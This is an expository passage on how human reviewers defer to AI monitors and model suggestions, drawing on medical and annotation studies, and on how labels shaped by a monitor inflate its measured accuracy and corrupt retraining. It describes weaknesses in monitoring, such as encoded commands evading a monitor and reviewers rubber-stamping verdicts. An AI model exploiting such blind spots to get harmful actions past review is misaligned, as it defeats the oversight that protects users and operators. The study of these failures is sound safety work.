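Some deference is good use of evidence. Suppose a reviewer who works blind catches 80% of harmful actions and wrongly suspects 1% of harmless ones. Out of the day's 10,000 actions, they will suspect 80 harmful and 99 harmless ones, so 45% of their suspicions will be right. Now suppose they learn that the monitor has not flagged the action they suspect. If the reviewer and the monitor make their errors independently, the reviewer suspects 16 of the 20 harmful actions the monitor missed and about 98 of the 9,801 harmless ones it left unflagged, so only 14% of their suspicions about unflagged actions are right.

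A reviewer who suspects an action is harmful should become less confident when the monitor doesn't flag it. Six of these unflagged suspicions are false for every one that is true, so the reviewer should still block the action if letting a harmful one through would be more than about six times as bad as stopping a harmless one. A command that might delete a customer's database clearly meets that threshold, but it is reasonable to allow one that might leave a messy folder.

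Deferring also becomes more reasonable as the monitor gets better. A reviewer who reads every unflagged action, at 30 seconds each, spends about five hours for each harmful action they catch. If the monitor's misses fall from 20 to 10, the same reading catches only eight, and each one takes about ten hours. Even an unbiased reviewer might then choose to read less.

The right amount of deference varies from case to case. In the earlier example of plain and encoded commands, the monitor missed 10% of harmful actions overall but 40% of the encoded ones, so a reviewer who knows only the overall figure will be too easily reassured about encoded commands. Reliability can also change without anyone noticing. Only ten of Alberdi and colleagues' 20 aided readers returned a questionnaire about the test. Four of the ten thought the aid had missed the same share of cancers as in the earlier trial, although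 the share had roughly doubled, and five found its marks more useful. These readers had learned a reasonable level of trust in the earlier trial and kept it when it was no longer justified.

Deference that is sensible for one reviewer can be bad for the company. When a reviewer drops a suspicion because the monitor raised no flag, their approval already includes the monitor's verdict. If the company treats that approval as a second opinion, it counts the monitor's verdict twice. No one else learns of the reviewer's suspicion, which was the only new information. The reviewer also has little reason to do the extra reading, since it takes their own time and the company bears most of the harm from a missed attack.

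### Wrong advice from language models

Language models give reasons along with their answers, which might help people spot errors or might make the errors more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

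The doctors who received flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages include the three cases on which both groups received good advice. If the whole difference came from the other three, wrong advice lowered first-choice accuracy on those by about 29 percentage points. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The comparison group received correct advice rather than none, as in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. The trial therefore shows that errors in the advice worsen diagnoses, but not whether the doctors would have done better without any advice.

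A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as an AI may have deferred to it or made the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment that helps separate these explanations. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some, chosen at random. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see the assistant's diagnoses and 38.8% of the time if they could not.

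So roughly two-thirds of the agreement with wrong answers would probably have happened anyway, because the same cases misled both the doctor and the assistant. The remaining 17 points are the best estimate of the assistant's influence, but the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant helped the doctors, who listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. One of the three researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

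How often reviewers defer may depend on how a model presents its answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases with GPT-4's own diagnoses, including its mistakes. When the model offered a single wrong diagnosis, radiologists gave the same answer in 25% to 31% of cases if it came with little or no explanation, and in 30% if it came with step-by-step reasoning. When the model gave a ranked list of five possibilities with a wrong one at the top, radiologists chose that one in 63% to 80% of cases. The model made different mistakes in each format, between four and seven out of 20, so a few unusually misleading cases could account for much of the difference. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were also the most accurate overall, 12.2 percentage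 points ahead of those with no AI help.

Physicians were more resistant in another experiment. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that when a model gave a wrong answer with a fluent explanation, laypeople's diagnostic accuracy fell by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Expertise evidently helps in some settings, but the Pakistani trial shows that neither a medical degree nor special training makes people immune.

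### Reviewers who do not defer

Many people distrust algorithms and ignore their warnings. In a Swedish screening trial of about 55,000 women, an AI system acted as a third reader alongside two radiologists. DOTmed, a trade news site, reported that clinicians recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI system flagged and 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist flagged, even though the system identified cancer at a higher rate. This looks like too little deference. The aided readers in Alberdi and colleagues' first study also failed to recall 19% of the cancers that the aid correctly marked.

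Reviewers who ignore flags can still make errors of omission. People learn from false alarms that a flag means little, but they can still believe that the absence of one means a lot. Alberdi and colleagues made this point about their aid, which marked so many healthy areas that a mammogram with no marks could be more informative than one with several. The coding-agent company's reviewers are in a similar position, because 99 of the monitor's 179 daily flags are false alarms. They may dismiss some real warnings and trust unflagged actions too much.

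The strongest evidence that people can catch a system's errors comes from a child-abuse hotline. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) studied workers who used a computed risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had produced wrong scores for some cases, and the workers were less likely to follow those scores, even though overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. Unlike most of the experiments on doctors, the study examined real decisions with serious consequences. The workers also had information from the call, so they could notice when a score did not match it. A reviewer who sees only an encoded command and the monitor's verdict has much less information for judging whether the verdict is right.

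*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed 13 studies that distinguished correct from incorrect AI advice. Incorrect advice often lowered performance, but people agreed with it less often than with correct advice and felt less confident when they received it. In a real-world trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But the classifier compared the notes as a whole, so it could easily have missed deference in the few cases where the chatbot was wrong.

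### Does deference grow with use?

These studies all show that people defer at least sometimes. To learn whether they defer more over time, researchers have to follow the same reviewers. Glickman and Sharot did this within a single experiment, and found that people's own first answers drifted further towards the biased network's as the trials went on. According to RSNA, the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study read faster as their session went on, but people speed up at most new tasks, so this doesn't show that they deferred more.

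Experiments that last an hour or two provide little evidence about how reviewers' deference changes over years on the job. Reviewers might become complacent, or they might gradually learn which of the monitor's verdicts to doubt. The confirmation rate that Sinha and Pandey reported for bookkeepers is an average over six months, so it shows no trend. Monthly records of how often reviewers override a monitor would show one, but a steady fall in overrides could mean that the monitor had improved. Deference has grown only if reviewers correct a smaller share of the monitor's remaining mistakes, after accounting for how hard those mistakes are to spot.

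The best-known study over several months measured how well doctors work without AI after they have become used to having it, which is slightly different from deference. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths in the bowel during an examination. From then on, they switched the system on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

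In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

If this effect is real, it matters for oversight because the doctors were worse at looking even with no AI verdict to defer to. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They also cite an earlier experiment in which physicians detected fewer breast cancers when they expected AI support. Loss of skill itself seems less likely, because the doctors averaged 28 years of experience and the change took only a few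 months. A lapse in attention would be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but the study cannot distinguish the two.

The fall in detection rates may also have causes unrelated to AI. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. In January 2022 Poland suspended its national screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones, or the doctors may have been more rushed, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those earlier results had been partly luck.

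The results for examinations with AI add to the doubt. Doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had achieved alone before it arrived. Yet a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that such systems raise detection by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials exaggerated the benefit, because doctors who had grown used to AI did badly in the comparison groups without it. More simply, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, hardly changed, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after.

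Later evidence on colonoscopy is mixed. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a "reassuring signal" that doctors can keep learning while they use such systems. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for one period with AI and another without it. Such trials would also need to measure detection repeatedly, because two three-month averages cannot show whether detection fell once and levelled off or was still falling when the study ended.

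## How the monitor's verdicts enter the labels it learns from

Reviewers' deference to a monitor can damage its training data even if that deference never grows, because the company stores each reviewer's decision as a label and trains the next version of the monitor on it. How much the monitor's verdict influences the label depends on the reviewer and the design of the review screen.

### From the screen to the record

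Suppose the coding-agent company's monitor flags an upload of log files and categorizes it as "data theft". The review page shows the flag beside an accept button. The reviewer might have called the upload careless, or even harmless, after opening the files, but only glances at the page and clicks accept. The software then records "data theft" next to the reviewer's name. An engineer who reads the record later will see what looks like a human judgement that the agent stole data, with no indication that the monitor chose the category.

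*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes a real page with this design. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues work at Anoki, whose software turns product listings into 15-second video ads made of AI-generated scenes. The scenes often get the product wrong, for example by adding a pocket to a pair of trousers. Several AI monitors, which the paper calls judges, check the product, the script, the captions and other parts of each ad. The reviewer sees each finding with its scene, the kind of problem and the evidence. A thumbs up writes the finding into the reviewer's own answer, and a thumbs down records a rejection. Accepting a finding also copies the monitor's choice of problem type, such as garbled text or a wrong colour. Reviewers kept that choice on 91% of the marks they made this way.

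The page has some protection against careless approval. Reviewers can't submit until nearly all of the ad has played and they have voted on every finding. They were also willing to disagree, and rejected 153 of the pronunciation monitor's 187 flags.

### The same ads with and without AI findings

Five of the company's reviewers judged 120 ads with the findings on screen. Two reviewers then judged 60 of those ads (280 scenes) with the findings hidden. The majority of each ad's reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of the scenes when the findings were shown, compared with an average of 26% for the two reviewers when the findings were hidden. The difference, calculated from unrounded figures, was 31 percentage points (95% confidence interval 24 to 39).

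One of the two reviewers was new to the ads, so part of the difference could come from comparing different people. The other had reviewed the same ads two weeks earlier with the findings on screen. This reviewer marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without them. Any memory of the findings would probably have made the two results closer.

Fading attention explains some of the second reviewer's drop. Without the findings, they marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last group, while their median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With findings, they had marked 61%, 50% and 59% on the same three groups. The findings may therefore have kept this reviewer attentive, which would be a benefit. But fading attention does not explain the whole gap, which was already 36 points in the first 20 ads, and the new reviewer's marks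 did not decline. The gap also remained when reviews without findings took at least 4.1 minutes, the median time with findings. In those reviews, 35% of scenes were marked, compared with 65% by the majority on the same ads.

### Were the extra marks right?

Reviewers may have accepted false alarms, or the monitor may have shown them real defects they would have overlooked. One reason to suspect false alarms is the product monitor's *precision*, the share of the cases it flags that are defective. Agarwaal and colleagues measured this on 120 scenes from other ads, which people had labelled before any of the monitors existed. The monitor flagged 56 scenes, and 26 of them were defective, a precision of 46%, but reviewers accepted 75% of its findings in the review round.

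However, precision depends on how common defects are, and the monitor flagged 70% of scenes in the review round compared with 47% in the blind-labelled set. In the blind-labelled set, it caught 26 of 29 defective scenes and wrongly flagged 30 of 91 sound ones. If its error rates were the same in the review round, about 65% of the scenes there would have to be defective for it to flag 70%, and about 84% of its flags would be right. Accepting 75% of its flags would then be slightly too strict.

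The reviews done without the findings suggest a much lower defect rate. The two reviewers marked 26%, close to the 24% of scenes that were defective in the blind-labelled set, so the monitor may have raised more false alarms on the new ads. But these reviewers are also a weak standard, because their agreement with each other on the product was only 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agarwaal and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell how many of the added marks are right.

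Some of the extra marks in such a system are surely right. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how people and language models label clues about a speaker, found that a model caught cases the study's annotators had missed. For example, the annotators had not labelled an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian.

Even if most of the extra marks were right, the labels would still leave out problems that the monitor missed. On scenes that more than one reviewer saw, reviewers marked 260 product problems that the monitor had flagged and 29 that it had not. A majority vote would keep 230 of the flagged problems but only three of the unflagged ones, because the rest had only one reviewer's mark. Companies use majority votes to make labels more reliable, and some of the lone marks were probably mistakes, but the vote would remove nearly everything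 that these reviewers added to the monitor's work.

### Annotation with model suggestions

The ad study's comparison without findings had only two reviewers. Larger experiments come from annotation, the work of labelling text or images as data for AI systems. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara recruited 410 people online to label quotes from community conversations. The main set was 200 quotes from New York, largely about Covid vaccination, with 20 possible labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

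Without AI help, the groups chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had given the same quotes. When people saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the share rose to 81–87%, depending on how the page presented them. The shift was large enough to change what a researcher would conclude from the data. Without suggestions, people applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to four quotes, the fewest for any personal reason for getting vaccinated, but with suggestions they applied it to 19. People did not work faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident.

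Labelling these quotes is a matter of interpretation, so the shift does not prove that the labels got worse. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested whether such shifts make labels worse, using students with months of experience in grammatical analysis. For each of 360 sentences, different students corrected three analyses, one by a person and one by each of two parsers (programs that analyse grammar). Another student then judged the corrected versions. Neither the correctors nor the judges knew where each analysis came from. Where the versions differed, the judges preferred the one based on the person's analysis in 57% to 64% of cases. This rose to 74% to 85% where a student had approved an analysis that only one of the parsers had produced. At least part of the shift towards the parsers was therefore error.

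The effect varies between datasets. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) asked people to classify objects in photographs, with and without a proposed answer. The proposal clearly influenced labels in one dataset of everyday photographs and for kitchen objects in another, but had little or no effect in a dataset of street scenes. The researchers attribute the difference to how ambiguous the objects look.

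*Label Smarter, Not Harder* (2023) models this influence as a "default effect", in which an annotator accepts the proposed label with some probability. Suppose that half of all people would call an object a bowl when working alone. If 30% accept the proposal "bowl" without thinking and half of the others choose it anyway, 65% of the labels will be "bowl". A model trained on these labels would overestimate how many people would call the object a bowl on their own.

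There is also some evidence that acceptance doesn't always grow with practice. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), one group accepted 73% of suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, and another went from 68% to 69%. This comparison covers only two rounds, though, and the rates include correct suggestions.

### Why the monitor looks better than it is

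When a company tests a model on labels that the model has influenced, the test partly measures how well the model agrees with itself. Schroeder and colleagues scored the same answers from each model against labels from people who had worked alone and labels from people who had seen that model's suggestions. They used F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of correct labels the model finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the first set of labels and 0.79 against the second. Meta's Llama scored 0.44 and 0.79.

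Such labels can also distort a comparison between two models. Berzak and colleagues' two parsers were equally accurate, at about 82%, when tested against analyses that a person had drafted. But each parser beat the other when tested against corrected versions of its own output. The first led by 89% to 85% on its corrected output, and the second led by 88% to 84% on its own. A company that tests a new monitor on labels made with the old one will therefore tend to favour the old one, and may reject a replacement that is just as good.

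The coding-agent company could see the same inflation without changing its monitor at all. Suppose the monitor keeps flagging 179 actions a day, 80 of them harmful, and missing another 20. Reviewers accept all 80 correct flags, but over three months they also accept more of the 99 false alarms and catch fewer of the misses. These invented daily counts show what the engineers would measure:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
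|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms that reviewers accept | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| Misses that reviewers catch | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Precision against assisted labels | 50% | 67% | 84% |
| True precision | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Miss rate against assisted labels | 14% | 8% | 3% |
| True miss rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the third month, for example, reviewers accept 150 of the 179 flags, so the monitor's precision appears to be 84%. They label 155 actions as harmful, and the monitor flagged all but five of those, so its miss rate appears to be 3%. Each day's labels would now include 70 harmless actions marked harmful and 15 harmful ones marked harmless, but the engineers would see a monitor that seemed to be improving quickly.

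Researchers can avoid some of this problem by collecting labels before they reveal the verdict. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, asked six people to judge whether AI agents had completed their tasks in 100 transcripts. After each person submitted an answer, the page locked it and showed an automatic evaluator's verdict and reasons. Before seeing the verdicts, the majority agreed with the evaluator on 76% of transcripts. Afterwards, people agreed with the verdicts in 84% of individual responses, which is not directly comparable with the majority figure. Zhang and colleagues rely mainly on the 76% figure because the evaluator's reasons may have influenced the later responses.

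### Approving a verdict or choosing a label

Reviewers can agree by clicking an accept button, but disagreeing may take more work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this extra work with 2,784 people who checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly read from company reports. Participants saw a figure and the question "Is this correct?" To reject it, half only had to answer "incorrect", while the others also had to type the right figure.

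People who had to type a figure made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. They also rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy was no worse (68%, versus 66% for the others). But a company that trains on these decisions would get labels closer to the AI system's answers, and it could not detect the shift from accuracy alone. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct the rejected ones.

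The kind of error that gets through also matters for training. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistakes such as a mistyped digit, but only 31% of those that broke a rule about which emissions to count. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so the rule errors may have been hard to spot even without them. Still, a model can learn a consistent mistake about a rule much more easily than scattered typing errors.

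*Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Singapore's government technology agency for testing AI applications. Reviewers see an AI judge's label, but instead of approving or rejecting it, they must select a label from the full set of options. The designers hope this will reduce automation bias, but their three-week pilot did not test whether it does. The tool uses the reviewers' labels to decide which AI judges to trust, so reviewers who copy the AI judge's label could help an unreliable judge pass.

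The annotation experiments suggest that people tend to follow a model's suggestions even when they have to choose the labels themselves. In two of Schroeder and colleagues' three versions, the page only listed GPT-4's suggestions as text under the quote. People had to select every label themselves, and they still chose most of the suggested ones. In the third version, the page highlighted the suggested labels in advance, and 38% of GPT-4's labels were chosen by all five people, compared with as few as 28% in the text versions and 8% without suggestions. Berzak and colleagues made students delete a mark beside each word to approve its analysis, so that nobody could approve one by overlooking it, but the parsers' errors still got through. None of these experiments compared an accept button with a free choice on the same cases, but seeing the verdict seems to influence labels more than the way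 reviewers enter their answers.

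## Retraining on influenced labels in clinical decision support

These annotation experiments show how a model's suggestions get into labels, but they provide little evidence about what happens after many rounds of retraining. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where software predicts which patients are likely to die or deteriorate and doctors use the predictions to plan care. The labels for such software are usually outcomes from the medical record, such as whether the patient died. The software can influence these labels too, even though they seem much more trustworthy than a reviewer's opinion, because doctors act on the prediction before the outcome occurs.

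### A false prediction that comes true

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical patient in intensive care who would survive with treatment. A model wrongly predicts that the patient will die. The doctors believe it and switch to palliative care, which relieves suffering without trying to cure, and the patient dies. The record shows a prediction of death followed by a death. When engineers retrain the model, this case counts as a correct prediction, and the model becomes more likely to predict death for similar patients.

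The opposite mistake doesn't spread in this way. If the model predicts survival for someone who would die whatever the doctors did, the patient receives treatment and still dies, so the label is correct. Adam and colleagues therefore simulated only false positives, meaning false predictions of death. They used records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019, in which about 10% of the patients died. The simulation works as follows:

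1. Engineers train a model on some of the records and choose a threshold that gives a set false positive rate, such as 20%.
2. The model predicts death or survival for each patient in the next batch of records.
3. For each patient, a random draw decides whether the doctors follow the model. They do so with probability γ (gamma), the *trust parameter*.
4. If the model predicted death, the patient actually survived and the doctors followed the model, the simulation changes the label from "survived" to "died". All other labels stay the same.
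5. Engineers retrain the model with the altered batch, adjust the threshold so that the false positive rate on the stored records is 20% again, and go on to the next batch.

The researchers measured the model's real performance on separate records that its predictions could not alter.

When the doctors followed every prediction, the false positive rate kept growing with the number of updates. When they followed only 50% to 90% of predictions, it grew much more slowly. The doctors' own accuracy mattered less. The results were similar whether doctors working alone would have wrongly expected death for 1% of survivors or for 20%.

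These trust levels are probably too high. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, people switched to the network's answer in only about a third of disagreements, and they had much less at stake than a doctor who withdraws treatment. Doctors would also be unlikely to trust the simulated model that much, because it is so often wrong when it predicts death. If 10% of patients die and the model wrongly predicts death for 20% of the others, at least 64% of its predictions of death are wrong. Adam and colleagues describe their study as a worst-case analysis.

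They also tried a more realistic rule, in which doctors trust the model less as its false positive rate rises. This slowed the damage for XGBoost but not for a random forest (both models combine many decision trees). The simulated doctors judged the model by its false positive rate on the original training records. The random forest's threshold rose over time, so it produced fewer false positives on those records and the doctors trusted it more, even though it was not improving on new patients. Scepticism protects the labels only if doctors have a good way to tell how often the model is wrong.

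### Why the area under the ROC curve can stay flat

Researchers usually summarise the performance of such a model by the area under its ROC curve, or AUC. The model gives each patient a score and flags those who score above a threshold. For every possible threshold, the ROC curve plots the share of deaths the model would flag against the share of survivors it would wrongly flag. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died scored higher than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so moving the threshold doesn't change it.

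Adam and colleagues started a simple model at a false positive rate of 20% and repeatedly updated it on labels it had influenced. Its AUC stayed steady while its false positive rate rose.

Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will die and 900 would survive with treatment. It wrongly predicts death for 180 of the 900. If the doctors trust it completely and don't treat those patients, all 180 die. The hospital's records now contain 720 survivors, and the model flagged none of them, so its false positive rate appears to be zero. The engineers had been willing to accept 20% in order to catch more deaths, so they lower the threshold until the model flags 144 of the 720. On the next 900 patients who would survive with treatment, it will wrongly predict death for 324, or 36%. One more round raises this to 49%. The AUC stays the same throughout because the order of the scores has not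 changed.

In the actual simulations, the older, correct records slow this process. Training on false deaths also raises the false positive rate without any threshold reset, because it pushes up the scores of similar patients. The rate rose even faster when Adam and colleagues left the threshold unchanged.

After launch, the share of recorded deaths that the model predicted should jump, because its mistakes now count as correct predictions. Adam and colleagues tested for this jump as a warning sign and could sometimes detect it after only 20 new patients. But a model trained on just 100 patients deteriorated so quickly that its false positive rate had risen from 20% to 46% by the time the test detected the problem, after 30 new patients.

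### Which data to keep and which to drop

Hospitals can't simply avoid retraining. When the labels were clean, a model updated every year did much better than one trained on the first two years and never changed. But when the model influenced its labels, the unchanged one did better.

The false positive rate rose fastest when each update used only the newest batch, and slowest when engineers kept all the old records, including the original training set. Retraining on the past year alone was among the worst methods, although earlier research on the same hospital had recommended it because it let the model adapt quickly when the hospital changed its record system. A method that helps a model adapt to change can therefore do harm when the model influences its own labels. On simple artificial data, however, the model got worse at first and then recovered as more correct labels accumulated.

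Adam and colleagues then tried removing suspect cases before each update. They compared three methods with an ideal one that removed exactly the false deaths:

- **Drop every patient for whom the model predicted death.** This worked best and came close to the ideal.
- **Drop recorded deaths at random.** If a batch contained more deaths than the original data would predict, the researchers removed that number of deaths at random. This worked nearly as well.
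- **Drop the least certain predictions of death.** This removes cases just above the threshold, where the model seems most likely to be wrong. It did worse than dropping deaths at random.

The third result is surprising. The method assumes that the model's scores are accurate probabilities and that patients don't change over time, and at least one of these assumptions probably failed. The first method's success also calls for some caution, because dropping predicted deaths raised the AUC on these records even without feedback, so some of the benefit did not come from removing false labels. The first method also discards every death that the model predicted correctly.

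### Thresholds, model size and silent trials

In a sequel, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) asked which design choices slow the process. They mostly assumed that every false positive becomes a label, as it would if the model made decisions alone.

One choice is the threshold, which engineers often set to maximize F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of true cases found. On the intensive-care records, this gave a false positive rate of 19%, while a stricter threshold with a slightly lower F1 at launch gave 9%. After the first few years of updates, the model with the stricter threshold had the better AUC on average. For the largest model, the stricter threshold also gave the better F1 in the end.

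A larger model can also be a disadvantage. The researchers compared a simple logistic regression with neural networks of up to four hidden layers. With clean labels, the largest network performed best once it had enough data. When the starting false positive rate was 20% and its errors became training labels, the largest network deteriorated much faster than the simple model because it had the capacity to learn the false labels in detail. At a starting rate of 10%, size made no clear difference. Standard techniques for preventing overfitting reduced the damage considerably.

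Updating the model more often did no measurable extra harm as long as engineers kept all the old data. If they trained only on a window of recent cases, frequent updates did more harm than infrequent ones.

The result most relevant to human review comes from two simulations that started with about the same number of wrong labels. In one, the model began with a false positive rate of 20%, but only half of its false positives became labels, as if people had corrected the rest. In the other, a stricter threshold cut the rate to 10%, and every false positive became a label. The model with simulated human correction held up considerably better. Those corrections were random, so they removed some errors of every kind, while the stricter threshold removed only borderline errors and left the ones the model was most confident about.

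The simulation may overestimate the value of human correction, however, because real reviewers don't correct errors at random. The coding-agent company's reviewers would probably catch most of the plain commands that the monitor missed but few of the encoded ones, which would leave a consistent error in the labels for the next monitor to learn.

Hospitals often test a new model in a *silent trial*, in which the model makes predictions for current patients but doctors don't see them. This tests accuracy at launch well, but it can't reveal error amplification, because a hidden prediction can't change anyone's treatment and so can't create a false label. A model could do well in a year-long silent trial and still deteriorate once doctors start using it. Adam and colleagues recommend simulating the planned updates on old records before launch and choosing the threshold and the model by their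 average performance over the whole simulation.

False labels are difficult to find afterwards. The researchers tested three ways of identifying them in data on incomes and on credit risk. In the income data, all three did better than chance at finding random labelling mistakes, but false labels created by the model were harder to find. In the credit data, no method did better than chance at finding the labels the model had made false. An expert can check some labels later, such as whether a test was necessary, but nobody can observe whether a patient who died in palliative care would have lived with treatment. Adam and colleagues suggest measuring how much the model influences doctors by recording their opinions before and immediately after the prediction appears, for a random sample of patients.

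### When a correct alert looks wrong

A correct prediction can also distort the data. If a model rightly warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and the doctors prevent it, the record shows an alert with no deterioration, which looks like a false alarm. Adam and colleagues do not count this as error amplification because it starts with a correct prediction and needs different remedies.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe both effects in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. In their example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, engineers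 retrain the model and it predicts 0% for similar patients. The original 9% may have been correct. But if ECMO improves enough to save more of these patients, the hospital will never find out, because none of them receive it.

Their example of the opposite effect is a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors respond to its warnings with fluids and drugs that keep the blood pressure from falling. More effective treatment therefore makes the model appear less accurate, and a hospital might abandon it even though it was saving lives.

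Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, describe this effect mathematically. Let X be what the hospital knows about a patient and Y be 1 if the bad outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The first score, ρ₀, estimates the risk before any score existed. The second, ρ₁, comes from data collected while doctors were acting on the first:

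ρ₀ estimates E[Y | X]

ρ₁ estimates E[Y | X, do(ρ₀)]

E[Y | X] is the average outcome, here the risk, for patients with characteristics X. "do(ρ₀)" means that the hospital calculated the first score and gave it to doctors. Suppose the first score shows that a certain drug raises the risk of emergency admission, and doctors take their patients off it. Few of those patients then have an emergency admission. A new score that links the patients' original prescriptions to these good outcomes will underestimate the drug's danger. If the hospital replaces the old score with the new one, doctors may start prescribing the drug again.

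Repeated retraining can make a risk score swing back and forth. Suppose a group of patients has a 50% risk of a bad outcome without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors treat anyone whose score is above 30%. The first score is 50%, so the doctors treat these patients and only 10% have the bad outcome. Retraining on those results lowers the score to 10%, so the doctors leave the group untreated and the risk goes back to 50%. The cycle continues for as long as the hospital keeps retraining, and the group goes without treatment in every second round despite its high risk.

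If doctors respond more gradually, the score can settle. Suppose they reduce the risk by half the score, in percentage points. A score of 50% leads to a risk of 25%, which becomes the next score. The scores after that are 37.5%, 31.25% and so on, approaching 33.3%. At that value, the score correctly predicts the risk that remains after doctors act on it. Liley and colleagues prove that both patterns can occur in their model, even if every score fits its data perfectly. They also show that a settled score doesn't guarantee the best use of limited treatment.

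A better way to build scores can look worse than the old one under these conditions, so a hospital may reject a real improvement. The most practical remedy Liley and colleagues suggest is a *hold-out set*, a random group of patients for whom the hospital calculates no score. These patients' outcomes show the risk without the score's influence, but the patients lose any benefit the score would have brought.

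### How large is the effect?

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated what happens when correct alerts save patients. They criticise earlier work on feedback loops for assuming unrealistically rigid obedience to wrong predictions. In their simulations, doctors prevent some of the correctly predicted deaths by acting on the alerts. The share of correct predictions that lead doctors to prevent a death is the *effective intervention rate*.

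The researchers divided intensive-care records into ten periods and retrained a model after each one, always setting the threshold to catch 90% of deaths. At the lowest effective intervention rate they tried, 5%, a single retraining lowered the AUC to 0.74 and raised the false positive rate to 73%, compared with 0.82 and 56% for a model that had no influence on care. The losses levelled off after two or three updates. Over all the updates, the false positive rate averaged 40% with no influence on care, 52% at an effective intervention rate of 5% and 59% at a rate of 50%.

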